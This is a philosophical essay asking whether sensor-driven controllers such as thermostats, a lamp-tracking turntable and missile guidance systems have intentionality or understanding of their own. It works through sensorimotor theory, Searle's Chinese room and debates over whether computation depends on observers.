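# Whether Machines That Steer by Their Sensors Have Understanding of Their Own

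## What it means to ask whether a controller understands

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) write that a missile guidance system that keeps an enemy aircraft in its sights has mastery of tracking. In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, Thompson (2012) replies that an observer merely attributes this mastery to the system, which has no knowledge of its own.

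The missile's guidance system is a controller, a device that compares sensor readings with a target value and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the one chosen on its dial, the set point, and switches the heating on or off. A household robot runs many such control loops at once, for the angle of each joint and the grip of each finger. Everyone in the dispute accepts that these devices work, and O'Regan (a psychologist), Noë and Thompson (both philosophers) could agree on exactly how the missile is built. They would still disagree about whether working this way gives a device its own understanding of its surroundings, or whether "understanding" is only a convenient word for what it does.

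### A camera on a turntable

A device much simpler than a missile is enough to show what is in dispute. A camera sits on a motorised turntable in a dark room with one lamp. Its picture is 600 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, so ten columns of pixels correspond to roughly one degree. A circuit finds the brightest column and subtracts the middle column's number from that column's number. With the lamp 6 degrees to the right of centre, the result is 60. A second circuit divides this by 20, which gives 3, and the motor turns the table 3 degrees to the right. The camera then takes another picture and the process repeats.

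Engineers call the remaining difference the error. Here it runs 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, because the device removes half of it each time. Write e(n) for the error after n steps and k for the fraction that the device removes:

e(n+1) = e(n) − k·e(n) = (1 − k)·e(n)

With k at one half, the camera points within a tenth of a degree of the lamp after six steps. Any other value between 0 and 2 also brings it into line eventually. At k = 1 it arrives in a single step, while at k = 1.5 it overshoots and comes back, as the error goes from 6 to −3 to 1.5 degrees. At k = 2 the table swings forever between 6 degrees on one side and 6 on the other. If the lamp also moves one degree further to the right at every step, the error with k at one half settles at 2 degrees, because each turn of the table removes one degree and the lamp's movement adds one.

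If we reverse the motor's wiring, the circuits still do the same subtraction and division, but the table first turns 3 degrees to the left, away from the lamp. The minus sign in the formula becomes a plus, so the error grows from 6 degrees to 9, 13.5 and then 20.25. The next step takes it past 30 degrees, the edge of the picture, and the lamp is no longer in view.

This account mentions light, a subtraction, a current and a rotation, but uses no mental words. An engineer could build either device from it and predict the device's behavior. It would be natural to add that the first turntable sees where the lamp is and wants to face it, and that the second has got things backwards. The philosophers disagree about whether these additions state further facts about the turntables or just redescribe the old ones in livelier language.

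### Aboutness and its kinds

One such further fact would be that some state of the device is about the lamp. Philosophers call this property intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, note that a belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and it misleads newcomers because "intentional" means "on purpose" in everyday English. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, points out that an intention to do something is just one of many states with intentionality in the philosophical sense. Beliefs, fears and memories also have it.

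Aboutness differs from ordinary relations in two ways. First, people can believe in something that does not exist, as they did in Poseidon, although nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist. Second, what a person believes about something can depend on how they identify it. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Strangler, but a person may believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Strangler is. (Both examples of belief come from Dennett and Haugeland.) The turntable, as described so far, has only ordinary relations to things. The lamp has to exist to light up a column of pixels, and if it is also the most expensive object in the room, a camera that has turned towards the lamp has turned towards the most expensive object in the room. So claiming that the number 60 is *about* the lamp means claiming more than that the lamp produced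 it.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm tried to supply a sharp test for this "more". He proposed that sentences about the mind are the ones in which swapping two names for the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. Allen recounts a counterexample that doesn't involve the mind. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, and the number of planets (by the count of the time) was nine, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven, since there might have been fewer. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition since, though Allen thinks research can go ahead without one, much as chemists worked on gold before they knew about atomic structure.

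There is more agreement on the need to sort cases, if not on how the sorting comes out. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, does it with three sentences about thirst:

- Someone who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty". If this is true, the speaker really has a desire to drink, whatever anyone else says or thinks about it. Searle calls this **intrinsic intentionality**.
- The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. The same string of letters might have meant something else, or nothing. This is **derived intentionality**, the kind that road signs and maps have.
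- A gardener says that the lawn is thirsty. This is a figure of speech, and the lawn has only **as-if intentionality**, which Searle is careful to say is not a kind of intentionality at all.

A fourth term, **original intentionality**, means aboutness that a state does not get from anyone else's thoughts or purposes. The usual example would be a person's belief that it is raining, as opposed to a cloud symbol on a weather map.

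Derived and as-if intentionality are easy to confuse in the case of a machine. Suppose the turntable's owner connects a small display that shows the number 6, and labels it "degrees off target". The display now means something, as a road sign does, and its meaning comes from the owner. But the label does not give the turntable a desire to face the lamp. If Searle is right, saying that the turntable *wants* to face the lamp ascribes only as-if intentionality to it, like saying that a lawn is thirsty. Someone who denies that a controller has any aboutness of its own may therefore mean either that its meaning comes from people or that it has no meaning at all.

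A thing can also gain borrowed meaning without changing physically. In *Intentionality*, Ellis imagines finding a slab of rock whose natural markings happen to match the layout of a town. At first the slab represents nothing. When the finder makes a stencil of the markings and gives it to a friend who plans to visit the town, the same pattern becomes a map.

### Why "original" and "intrinsic" can come apart

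Many authors treat "original" and "intrinsic" as synonyms. Ellis, for example, defines original intentionality as the sort that is intrinsic to a mind. Van Moer (2006) complains that philosophers keep confusing the two and that the literature contains no strict definition of "intrinsic intentionality". Conflating them does little harm in most discussions, but the difference can decide an argument about machines.

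The difficulty lies in the word "intrinsic". Searle stipulates that he means by it only the real thing, as opposed to the as-if and the derived. He sets aside the ordinary usage, in which an intrinsic property is one that a thing has apart from its relations to anything else. His example of that usage is the moon, which has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth.

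Two nerve cells could be exactly alike today even though a toad inherited one from ancestors that used such cells to catch food, and the other formed by chance a minute ago. According to one family of theories, a state gets its content from the history that explains why it is there, so the toad's cell may signal prey while its duplicate signals nothing. The content of the toad's cell is then original, since the toad did not borrow it from anyone. It is also intrinsic in Searle's stipulated sense, because it does not depend on an observer ascribing it. But it is not intrinsic in the way that the moon's mass is, because no examination of the two cells as they are now could tell them apart.

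This matters for a common line of thought about machines: open one up, find nothing but currents and numbers, and conclude that whatever meaning they have must come from people. If a history theory is true, the conclusion does not follow, since the inside was the wrong place to look. (A history theory may of course be false, and it may be true and still give nothing to a turntable that an engineer built last week.)

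### Aboutness, understanding and consciousness

The question "Does the machine have a mind?" tends to combine three questions that can have different answers: whether any of the machine's states are about anything, whether it understands anything, and whether it is conscious.

Ellis gives an example of aboutness without understanding. Someone types "Horses are really cool!" into an online translator and gets back a line of Chinese. Some of the characters are about horses, since Chinese speakers use them to talk about horses, yet most people would say that the program understood nothing in either language. Skill can also occur without awareness. O'Regan and Noë describe a driver deep in conversation who steers and adjusts his speed to the traffic but never notices that the car ahead is red. With respect to the things he doesn't notice, they say, he is no different from an automatic pilot.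 They credit the guidance system with mastery, but reserve "visual awareness" for using such a skill in thought and planning, which they allow a machine might also do. And there may be consciousness without aboutness, if Searle is right that a pain is conscious but represents nothing beyond itself.

Understanding is probably the hardest of the three to define. The translator example suggests that it takes more than producing meaningful symbols. O'Regan and Noë disagree with Thompson about whether it takes more than skill. Searle relies heavily on the notion, but Allen remarks that Searle never makes it entirely clear. On most accounts, a system that understands its surroundings must at least have states that are about them for the system itself, not just for its owner. If so, a controller with only borrowed aboutness would also lack understanding. Someone who thinks practical skill is enough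 for understanding could reject this step and say that skill doesn't require inner states with content.

The subject here is aboutness and understanding, and consciousness is discussed only where an author ties it to one of them. Whether it should be tied to them is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* lists as an open question whether states that are about things must be conscious. Searle connects the two when he explains real thirst as a conscious feeling that includes a desire to drink. Thompson separates them more. He argues that the guidance system lacks a point of view because of how it is organised, and then treats the felt side of experience as something the right organisation would not by itself explain.

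### Being wrong as a test of content

Suppose the lamp goes out and a car's headlights throw a reflection on the wall, 6 degrees to the right of centre. The circuits produce the number 60, as they did before, and the table turns. The device has made a mistake if the number is about the lamp, but not if it is about whatever is brightest in the room, which is now the reflection. We can always interpret the number so that it is never wrong, by taking it to be about the lamp, a reflection or anything else that might produce it. But then "about" means only "caused by", and a footprint or a case of sunburn has as much content as a belief.

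This is why the possibility of error makes a good test. A state that could not be wrong whatever happened would not represent the world as being one way and not another. (The 6 degrees that engineers call the error are not an error in this sense. The lamp really was 6 degrees off, and the number was correct.)

A standard of correctness is easy to find if people may supply it. The owner bought the turntable to follow the lamp, so its response to the reflection counts as a mistake. Dennett and Haugeland make the same point about the coin tester in a vending machine, which detects quarters, rather than metal discs of a certain size and weight, only because its designers, owners and users mean it to. The standard covers what a device does as well as what it registers. The turntable with the reversed wiring fails if its purpose is to follow the lamp. If an astronomer bolts it under a telescope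 to keep the lens from pointing at the sun, 6, 9, 13.5 is exactly what she wants, though the wiring is the same. The turntable that worked well with the lamp would ruin her instrument.

Having the number of the middle column in its memory does not give the device its own standard. The reversed turntable has the same number in the same place, and for the astronomer it marks the direction to avoid. Adding a circuit that reverses the motor when the offset grows would not supply a standard either. The device would then correct itself in a sense, but the builder could as easily have installed a circuit that reverses the motor when the offset shrinks, and nothing in either circuit makes it the right one.

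A controller's state has content of its own only if it can be wrong by a standard that would still hold if no person had any purpose for the device or any opinion about it. Being wrong by its owner's standard is not enough. Passing this test would not show that the controller understands anything, still less that it is conscious. O'Regan and Noë say that mastery only makes sense relative to the behaviour and purpose of a system in its usual setting, which leaves open whose purpose that has to be. Thompson thinks it has to be the system's own, and that a missile has no purpose of its own because it does nothing to keep itself in existence.

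## The view that skilled tracking is already a kind of understanding

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project did not succeed, as *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the present state and an intended one. That idea is a forerunner of O'Regan and Noë's claim that a missile can master tracking.

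### Purpose as negative feedback

Wiener and Bigelow, with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, turned the idea into a definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They compared what goes into an object with what comes out, leaving its inner structure aside. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock doesn't qualify, because its hands move in an orderly way but not towards any particular final position. A gun doesn't qualify either, because its owner can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does, and they described it as "intrinsically purposeful".

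The torpedo is distinguished by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the movement. The turntable that follows a lamp has it too. The paper is not quite consistent about whether purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. It suggests that all such behaviour does, but then allows exceptions such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is over too quickly for a signal from the frog to correct it.

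The definition is attractive because one analysis covers both machines and animals, including the ways they go wrong. If a light-seeking machine overcorrects badly enough, it swings past its target by more each time. With k at 2.5, for example, the turntable's error would go from 6 degrees to −9 and then 13.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they raise a glass of water, until it spills. They also graded purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, whereas the turntable trails a steadily moving lamp because it cannot extrapolate.

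The phrase "may be interpreted" leaves open who does the interpreting. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, raised the difficulty of identifying the goal of anything inanimate without tacitly bringing in human purposes. If a thermostat's sensor reads 10 degrees too low and its dial is set to 20, it holds the room at 30 and returns it to 30 after someone opens a window. An observer who attends only to the room and the heating should conclude that 30 is its goal. We say instead that it is failing to keep the room at 20, because we know what people use the dial for.

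Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors and controls drove the car instead of a person. It may make none for predicting the car's path, and we can find out which final condition the mechanism is heading for by watching the last few metres. But the thermostat also heads reliably for a final condition, and that condition is the wrong one. We can tell from feedback which state a device tends towards, but not whether reaching that state is a success.

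### What the missile masters

O'Regan and Noë are interested in how a system's own movements change what its sensors receive, which is more specific than whether it reaches a goal. They call a lawful relation of this kind a **sensorimotor contingency**. Suppose a missile carries the turntable's camera, with ten columns of pixels to the degree. If the missile turns 5 degrees to the left, the image of the aircraft ahead shifts 50 columns to the right. If the missile slows and the aircraft draws away from 500 metres to 1,000, the image of its 20-metre wingspan shrinks from about 23 columns to about 11. Good steering has to allow for these relations. If the image shifts 70 columns to the right during the 5-degree turn, only 20 of them are due to the aircraft's motion, and a system that attributed all 70 to the aircraft would badly misjudge where the aircraft was going.

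O'Regan and Noë say that a working guidance system is "tuned to" these contingencies, "knows all about" them and "has mastery over" them. The quotation marks are theirs, and leave some doubt about how literally to take the words. They then imagine the system out of order. The camera still samples the scene and the system still registers the result, but it no longer uses that result properly to steer, so it has lost its mastery of tracking. Taking in information is therefore not enough for mastery, because the broken system does that too.

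They distinguish two classes of contingency. The first depends on the sensing apparatus. When an eye turns, the image shifts across the retina, and when it blinks, the image goes blank, whatever the person was looking at. Hearing follows different laws, since a blink does nothing to a sound but turning the head changes the delay between the two ears. The second class depends on the object. If we rotate a pitcher, its handle disappears behind the body and comes out on the other side, which never happens with a bottle. If the eye moves along a straight line, the stimulation doesn't change. This would hold even if the optic nerve were scrambled, so a brain could use it to detect straightness whatever code its signals came in.

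The shift of the image when the missile turns belongs to the first class, and would be the same if it were following a cloud. The way a particular type of aircraft swerves seems to belong to the second. O'Regan and Noë imagine a missile that stores separate programs for different types of aircraft. It has mastered all of them but uses only the one that fits the aircraft it is following, and O'Regan and Noë count only mastery in current use as perceiving.

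The best reason to think of this as understanding comes from another of O'Regan and Noë's examples. Engineers are exploring the wreck of the *Titanic* with a remote-controlled vessel when a sea monster mixes up the cables, so the lights and dials on the control panel no longer make sense. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which lights belong to which sensors. O'Regan and Noë think that a brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as coming from the eye rather than the ear. If they are right, a system can identify its signals by how they change, without needing anyone to label them the way the turntable's owner labelled the display. The example gives less support to the claim that the missile understands, because the missile's designers worked out the connections in advance and the guidance system had nothing left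 to discover.

This understanding is practical. Few people could describe how the look of a curved surface changes as they move their eyes over it, yet someone with new glasses notices at once that things distort in unfamiliar ways. For O'Regan and Noë, seeing in the full sense takes more than practical mastery. The distracted driver becomes visually aware of the other car's colour only when he thinks about it or mentions it. Awareness also comes in degrees. For example, a driver may realise that a traffic light will make him late without noticing its redness. On this view, the missile lacks awareness because it doesn't think or plan, not because it is a machine.

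### The same device at a fun fair

O'Regan and Noë say that mastery depends on a system's purpose and "habitual setting". If the missile's guidance system were installed in a fairground ride, for example, the ride might need frightening lunges and violent braking, which a real missile should avoid, so "mastery" might require a different set of laws. They add that even the out-of-order missile has "a kind of ineffectual mastery", although they had just said that it no longer has mastery of tracking.

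Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, asks what "ineffectual" can mean here, apart from failing to meet the designs we have stipulated. We could just as well say that the broken missile has perfectly mastered some other contingencies, the ones that describe what it actually does. Hutto argues that we could never tell which missile was faulty just by comparing their behaviour, however carefully, and that we can tell because we know what missiles are for.

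For the missile, the fun-fair remark amounts to conceding that the standard comes from outside, unless the phrase "habitual setting" can supply a standard without help from people. If the phrase means that a device ought to do whatever it usually does, the standard can never show that a settled pattern of behaviour is a mistake. A missile that has been faulty since it left the factory, and veers off on every test, would count as skilled at veering off.

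A better defence is to accept the outside standard and deny that it makes the skill any less the missile's. An examiner chooses the piece and decides what counts as playing it well, but it is still the pianist who can play it. In the same way, an air force decides that hitting the aircraft counts as success, and the missile does the tracking. This seems right as far as ability goes. It doesn't give the missile any content of its own, because that would take a standard that held whatever people wanted from the device, and it is at this point that Thompson's charge of merely attributed mastery has most force. (The comparison is also kind to the missile. The pianist knows what the examiner wants.)

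The concession need not extend to animals, which O'Regan and Noë mainly have in mind, because nobody has to assign a cat the purpose of catching mice. But they also suggest that machines could have visual awareness, so they need to explain what would give a machine's mastery its purpose.

### Is being tuned a way of knowing?

Hutto has a second objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the standard. He agrees with O'Regan and Noë that perceiving is a way of exploring the world rather than having inner pictures, but he thinks they are wrong to call it knowledge. A falling rock accelerates at 32 feet per second squared, and an equation describes its fall exactly, but nobody supposes the rock has mastered the equation. Hutto sees no reason to treat a sensory system differently just because its workings are more complicated and inside a skull.

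He also compares seeing with breathing. When lungs fail, the cause is a mechanical fault or the wrong surroundings, never ignorance. Tying one's shoelaces, by contrast, is know-how, because a person learns it and can demonstrate it even without being able to put it into words. People can't demonstrate how they see. They also go on seeing a thing when their expectations about how it will look turn out wrong, so seeing can't consist simply in having those expectations. Hutto would keep a weaker theory, that what it is like to see a stationary object depends on the fact that its image would shift one way if the eye moved left and the other way if it moved right. The person doesn't need to know this, in any sense of "know".

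A defender can reply that the rock obeys a law without using one. *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Pak, 2023) calls a physical law about how movement changes sensory input a "constraint", which holds for anyone with the same sensors and movements. It calls an agent's ability to use the constraint to bring something about "attunement". If a baseball player runs so that the image of a fly ball keeps rising at a constant speed and growing at a constant rate, she will be in the right place when the ball comes down. It is a constraint that the ball's image shifts right when she runs left, and she shows attunement when she runs left because the ball has veered that way. The broken missile is still subject to the constraint, since its camera image shifts whenever it turns, but it has lost the attunement. The rock never had any, because no signal about where the ground is affects how it falls.

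Hutto partly grants this. He allows that keeping pace with a changing target would be a kind of attunement, provided nobody takes it to involve consulting rules inside the head. A defender of this view can accept that condition. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, compare perceiving to riding a bicycle, which is the ability to keep one's balance in the wind and on rough roads, avoid obstacles and take curves. They consider it unhelpful to add an inner representation that the rider uses. If cycling is know-how even though the cyclist follows no inner rules, the absence of inner rules doesn't show that the missile lacks know-how.

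The reply answers the comparison with the rock better than the one with the lungs. The body breathes faster when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, which is the kind of negative feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues described. If using feedback well is enough for practical knowledge, then whatever regulates our breathing has some, and so does a thermostat. Some defenders may accept this, but the rest have to find something that a cyclist has and a thermostat lacks.

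### Sensing, perceiving and breadth

Degenaar and O'Regan propose that the missile differs from a perceiver in the breadth of its capacities. They credit the missile with a **sensing capacity**, which is mastery of the relations that currently hold between its possible movements and its sensory input. They regard this capacity as an objective property of the missile because it shows in how the missile responds appropriately when the target moves. (Calling the response appropriate raises the problem of the standard again.) **Perceptual capacities** are sensing capacities that a perceiver can use in a wide range of situations and express in a wide range of behaviours. Someone who sees the colour of a cup can point to the cup or name its colour, whereas the missile can only steer.

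Degenaar and O'Regan doubt that anyone could draw a precise line between perceivers and other systems, and they do not try to. They rely on a comparison with intelligence. A machine with a single capacity cannot act intelligently, however good it is at its one task. If a machine had many capacities and used them flexibly, we might call it intelligent without needing to find a further "intelligence-capacity" in it. Perhaps consciousness is like this too. Adding speech or planning to a very limited machine would not persuade most people that it was conscious, but that might be because it could do so little else.

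To test the idea, Degenaar and O'Regan imagine two systems. The first is alive but can do only what a guidance system does. It has a basic metabolism, and an artificial part supplies it with nutrients only when the system guides the missile successfully. The second is artificial but has an enormous range of human abilities. It walks, talks, responds to people's moods and writes papers on the mystery of its own conscious experience. But it runs on batteries and doesn't repair itself, so it eventually wears out. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires a self-producing organisation, like that of a living cell, would have to say that only the first system could be conscious, whereas Degenaar and O'Regan's view favours the second.

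Their argument depends on how people learn to talk about experience. We learn when to say that someone has noticed or missed something by attending to what they say and do, which requires no knowledge of metabolism. The second system would sometimes behave as if it had noticed something and sometimes as if it had missed it, so we could draw the distinction for it as we do for people. Defenders of the rival view would have to find out whether it has a metabolism. The first system has no behaviour that would let us tell conscious responses from unconscious ones, and its life might be no richer than a bacterium's.

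Degenaar and O'Regan do not claim to have proved this. They accept that life may be necessary for developing so many abilities, but they insist that it would then be like the scaffolding used to build a stone bridge, which is no part of the bridge. They call their view the default because it appeals to fewer factors than its rival, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who adds life as a further factor. A critic could reply that fewer factors are better only if none is missing. How we learn a word also doesn't settle what it refers to, since people could pick out gold long before they knew about its atoms.

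Adding more control loops doesn't obviously supply a standard of error either. If an owner's wishes decide when one loop has gone wrong, they could do the same for a thousand. But loops can interfere with one another, and some philosophers think this matters. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for error in the relations among a system's patterns of sensing and acting, which they call schemes. A scheme presupposes certain things about the others and about the goals it serves, and failure shows up as a breakdown in their coordination. They apply this to babies who, after finding a toy several times in one place, watch someone hide it in another and still reach for the first. On their account, the baby is mistaken because its own schemes and goals are no longer coordinated, so no outsider has to declare it a mistake.

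A missile that only tracks has no second scheme for its tracking to disrupt. A household robot could have several schemes, and one might disrupt another, as when its arm swings a glass too fast for its fingers to hold. Whether dropping the glass would be a failure for the robot or only for its user depends on whether holding it was ever the robot's goal.

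## The view that a machine's meanings come from its makers and users

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that we find it natural to attribute purposes to our tools because they are extensions of our own purposes. He regards it as metaphor to say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, or that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. In his later terms, the "20" on the thermostat's dial has derived intentionality, but the thermostat's "perceiving" is merely as-if. On this view, a household robot that drops a glass has failed only to meet its user's goal, because the robot had no goal of its own to hold the glass.

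Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He says that he understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. But he thinks that an automatic door or a thermostat understands nothing, just as he understands no Chinese, and that the same is true of a computer, whatever program it runs.

### A clerk in the turntable

Searle aimed his best-known argument at a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers that he didn't, although the story never mentions it. Supporters of what Searle calls strong AI took this as literal understanding. (Weak AI, to which he has no objection, treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind.)

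Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and three batches of Chinese writing, which the people outside call a script, a story and questions. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and they identify every symbol by its shape alone. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, and as good as his own answers to questions about English stories. Yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so the program can't be what gives anyone understanding.

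We can do the same with the turntable by imagining that a clerk sits in its base and does the work of its circuits. He receives a slip of paper with the number of the brightest column, written in numerals he can't read. He finds the matching shape in a table, copies the shape printed beside it, and posts the copy through a slot to the motor. The camera follows the lamp as well as before, though the clerk doesn't know there is a lamp.

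### Cameras, motors and more symbols

The **robot reply** holds that Schank's computer lacked understanding because it had never been near a restaurant, and that a computer inside a robot that perceives and moves about would have genuine understanding. Searle answers that he would still understand nothing if the room were inside the robot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts that, in this version, some of his Chinese symbols come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive motors in the robot's arms and legs. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) add in *From Maps to Metabolism* that Searle saw the reply as a concession, since anyone who asks for cameras and motors accepts that cognition takes more than handling symbols. Windridge and Thill (2018) point out that a computational model running in a robot is exactly the case that Searle rejects.

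For controllers, the whole argument comes to this:

1. A program is purely formal, meaning that it handles symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person can carry out any program without understanding what its symbols are about.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.
4. Sensors and motors only add more symbols, and more rules for handling them.
5. So running a program in a body is not enough either.
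6. A controller has nothing else that could give it understanding.
7. So whatever meaning its states have comes from people, or is only a manner of speaking.

The argument depends most on the sixth step. If the clerk example works, it shows that the turntable's program doesn't give it any understanding. But the turntable also has a lens, a motor and a lamp in front of it. Whether these matter is a separate question, which Searle has to answer by saying what brains have that turntables lack.

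The example also concerns language, which most controllers don't use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions that a fancy robot might have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding any natural language. We would then learn little about such a robot from its failure to understand Chinese, since dogs don't understand it either.

### When the system has a body

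Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle answers this **systems reply** by supposing that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system, Searle argues, and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders suggest that a second subsystem in the man's head understands it instead. Searle replies that the man's English subsystem knows that the stories are about hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

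The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by David Cole that counters Searle's argument. In it, each of Cole's nerve cells is conscious and thinks only in Chinese, yet together the cells could still make up a person who understands English and no Chinese. So the ignorance of a part doesn't show that the whole is ignorant, which is why Searle needs the memorising step.

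That step is harder when the system has a body. The clerk can memorise his table of shapes but not the camera and motor, which the system needs to follow the lamp. To absorb the whole system, he would have to use his own body in their place. Suppose he wears a blindfold with a camera on top, hears the camera's symbols through an earpiece and turns his head according to the rules. He would probably soon notice that a certain sound always follows when he turns left. This is how O'Regan and Noë's engineers learn what the lights on their scrambled control panel mean.

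Searle could fairly respond that a clerk who works this out is using a mind he already had, and that the rule book contains no instruction to notice anything. The example therefore doesn't show that the robot understands. But it does suggest that adding a body changes more than the number of symbols, because the symbols going out now affect the ones coming in, and how they do so depends on where things are.

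The systems reply is therefore somewhat stronger when the system has a body, because the whole turntable does the tracking and we can no longer fit all of it inside the clerk. But this doesn't show that the turntable understands anything. Searle complains that the systems reply simply insists that the system must understand, and the complaint seems fair here, since everyone agreed at the start that the turntable tracks the lamp.

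### Who decides what a circuit computes?

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that a computer really does run a program, but he later questioned this too. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, summarise him as later claiming that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, because the same physical states allow incompatible readings. If so, a controller's symbols depend on people both for what they mean and for being symbols at all.

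Bishop and Nasuto illustrate this with a logic gate, an example they take from Spencer and colleagues. The gate has two inputs and one output, and behaves like this:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

Suppose a logic gate outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes "and" if 5 volts stands for "true", but "or" if 0 volts does. Bishop and Nasuto concede that larger circuits allow fewer consistent readings, but they think some choice always remains. They also describe a program that plays chess against a person in one setting and controls the colours of a strip of lights in an art installation in another. They think only people's use of the program determines which of these it is doing.

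Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, makes the point about computation in general. (Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but says the paper doesn't reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).) He argues that nothing counts as computation until a **mapmaker**, an agent with experiences, has divided continuous physical events into a finite set of meaningful states. The same series of voltages could represent a melody, that melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages determines which. Searle holds that programs don't produce minds. Lerchner adds that programs can't exist without minds, so he thinks it is a mistake to expect experience to come from computation, which already depends on it.

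Much of this looks less threatening once the circuit controls something. For example, the gate could control a heating system, with the first input at 5 volts when the room is cold, the second at 5 volts when the window is shut, and an output of 5 volts turning on the heating. On the "and" reading, the heating comes on if the room is cold and the window is shut. On the "or" reading, it stays off if the room is warm or the window is open. Both readings describe the same behaviour, and the heating works without anyone choosing between them.

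Ma and Kanai defend this kind of reply in general terms. They agree that the labels "0" and "1" depend on an observer, but argue that the causal organisation does not, because the labels don't make the gate switch. They also accept that a single series of voltages could mean anything, but a mechanism is organised so that it would go through different series under different conditions. The turntable turns right for a lamp on the right and would have turned left for a lamp on the left, even if we call its states share prices.

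They argue that if consciousness is a matter of computation at all, the relevant property must meet two conditions. It must stay the same under any relabelling of the system's variables that preserves their structure, as a triangle's angles stay the same when we swap the axes of the graph. It must also show up in how the system responds when someone intervenes on it. They don't claim that meeting both conditions makes anything conscious, and they leave open whether a system's purposes or its relations to its surroundings also matter. So if they are right, the turntable's organisation is a fact about the turntable, but something else must make it a mistake for the turntable to turn towards a reflection.

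Bishop and Nasuto respond to an earlier statement of Kanai's position. They say that "the right causal organisation" names a type of system rather than a particular one, and that someone still has to decide which systems belong to the type. This argument seems to prove too much, because "living thing" also names a type, and they wouldn't want to conclude that a cat is alive only because a biologist classifies it that way. They make a better argument when they suggest that two systems might share their causal organisation while only one of them has anything at stake in what happens to it. But that argument depends on what the other system lacks, and no longer on who is describing it.

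### A thermostat without a program

Many thermostats contain no computer. A strip made of two metals bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other, and it breaks an electrical contact at the temperature set on the dial. Nothing in this device handles symbols by their shape, as the clerk in the Chinese room does, so Searle's thought experiment doesn't apply to it, and he doesn't claim that it does. He argues against the idea that a program is enough for a mind. He even says that only a machine could think, as long as it is a brain or has internal causal powers equivalent to a brain's.

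Suppose the owner of a thermostat replaces its metal strip with a chip that keeps the room at the same temperature. Searle's argument about programs applies only to the new thermostat, yet hardly anyone would say that the old one understood more. So our reason for thinking that a thermostat understands nothing probably isn't an argument about programs.

Lerchner tries to extend his argument to analogue devices. He says that an analogue clock is metal moving according to the laws of mechanics, and that it computes the time only because someone takes a certain position of the hands to mean three o'clock. This is true of clocks, whose hands are useful only when somebody reads them. But a thermostat's metal strip can switch off the heating in an empty house without anyone reading it. Lerchner could answer that the strip doesn't compute anything and so has no content. But then his argument about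 computation doesn't apply to the strip, and he needs another reason to think that only a computing or experiencing thing could have states about the temperature.

On Lerchner's account, a person forms the concept of red by meeting many instances of it, filtering out the differences and keeping a stable core, which is a physical state of the living person. He holds that a symbol in a machine is just a token that someone has assigned to the concept. He adds that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because of what the voltage stands for. A critic could say much the same about a nerve cell, which fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. Lerchner answers that subjective experience "is a given" in an organism because of its physical and metabolic constitution. This may be true, but he needed to explain this difference between organisms and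 machines.

### Connecting symbols to the world

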